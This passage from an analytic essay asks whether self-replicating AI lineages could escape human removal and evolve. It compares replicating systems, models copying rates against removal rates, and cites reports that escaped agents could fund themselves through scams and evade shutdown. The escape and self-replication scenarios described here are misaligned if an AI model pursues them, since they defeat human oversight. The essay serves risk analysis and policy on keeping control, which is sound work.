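| Dog | Yes | Strays only | Yes | Strays scavenge | Some strays might |
| House cat | Yes | Usually | Yes | Some hunt their food | Often |
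| Ordinary computer worm | Yes | Yes | Not if copies are identical | Needs none | Until people repair the flaw |
| Conway automaton | By design | By design | Possible, not shown | Not shown | No, it rents servers and models |
| GPT-4o | No | No | Designers gave later models some of its warmth | No | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Produces altered successors | Yes, under a rule people set | Yes | No, researchers pay | No |
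| Replicas in Palisade's test | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Needs none | Not tested |

The house cat comes closest to meeting every condition, and few people worry about it. Even a lineage that meets them all may do little harm, because the conditions concern how it spreads, not what it does.

The worm spreads without permission but never changes, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents change in every round but can't spread without their researchers. A system that could both spread on its own and improve would meet the conditions that matter most for the argument. The replicas in Palisade's test can spread on their own, at least against easy targets. They are also language models that can write code, so it is not hard to imagine them improving too, though nobody has shown them doing so.

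### A line or a matter of degree

Whether a lineage persists after a veto depends on whether it copies itself faster than people remove it. Suppose people remove 20 percent of its instances each month. If each instance makes 0.19 copies a month, 1,000 instances fall to about 886 in a year and 299 in ten years. If each makes 0.21, they grow to about 1,127 and then 3,300. As with infectious diseases, a small difference in the copying rate can determine whether a lineage dies out or grows.

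The explanation of its spread changes more gradually. Suppose each instance in a lineage leaves 0.1 new copies a month, and people start nine tenths of them while the instance itself starts the rest. If these proportions slowly reverse, an incentive account explains less and less about new copies, but it doesn't suddenly stop working at any point. It may still explain most of the removals.

Boudry and Friederich describe a gradual change in the opposite direction in human culture. People once adopted songs, rituals and beliefs from one another without much reflection, and it was useful to ask which of these were most likely to be copied. As people began to deliberately shape their traditions, explanations based on human intentions became more informative. This change had no exact date, and Boudry and Friederich likewise say that domestication "comes in degrees and has no sharp boundaries".

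AI systems that escaped would start with whatever traits their developers had selected. One of Boudry's readers compared them to feral dogs, which still wag their tails and are more inclined to lick people than bite them because they descend from animals that people bred. The developers' incentives would still explain the initial traits, and selection among the copies would explain later changes. How long the initial traits lasted would depend on how fast copies varied and whether docile copies were easier to remove.

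The sharp line is more useful to a regulator, but waiting until a lineage reached it would be unwise. The Rana and Singh rules against self-deployment and unsupervised cloud purchases would keep *c* low, and revocable signatures would raise *r* wherever hosts checked them. Adopted before the line is reached, both measures would widen the margin between *r* and *c*.

### Which conditions present systems meet

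By December 2026, AI systems had met the two copying conditions in tests. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, treated such results as a reason for urgency but granted that the copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The copying makes a transition to their ecosystem scenario possible.

In several AI experiments where people set the rules, heritable differences affect copying. No published evidence shows this happening in a lineage of AI agents that spreads against people's wishes. Nor has anyone documented an AI agent that covers all its costs for long through its own work, let alone through trade that does not depend on human buyers.

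Evidence about the veto is less direct. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) found that in February and March 2026 agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust against active attempts to shut them down. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* summarises an analysis in which METR judged that escaped agents could earn money from scams, and that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of them. The two findings are compatible because a company can search its own computers far more thoroughly than authorities can search everyone else's. The human veto is therefore strongest before an escape.

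Premise 2 still describes most AI systems well. In November 2026 *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* noted that humans retain considerable influence over which systems are deployed, funded and replicated. No escape has been documented, but this is only moderately reassuring, because a lineage that survived by avoiding detection would be the last to appear in the records. Müller and colleagues also complain that AI development is not transparent enough for anyone to be confident about timing. Clear evidence that the threshold had been crossed would be a lineage outside any test that kept growing while people tried to remove it, with later copies surviving longer than earlier ones because of inherited traits.
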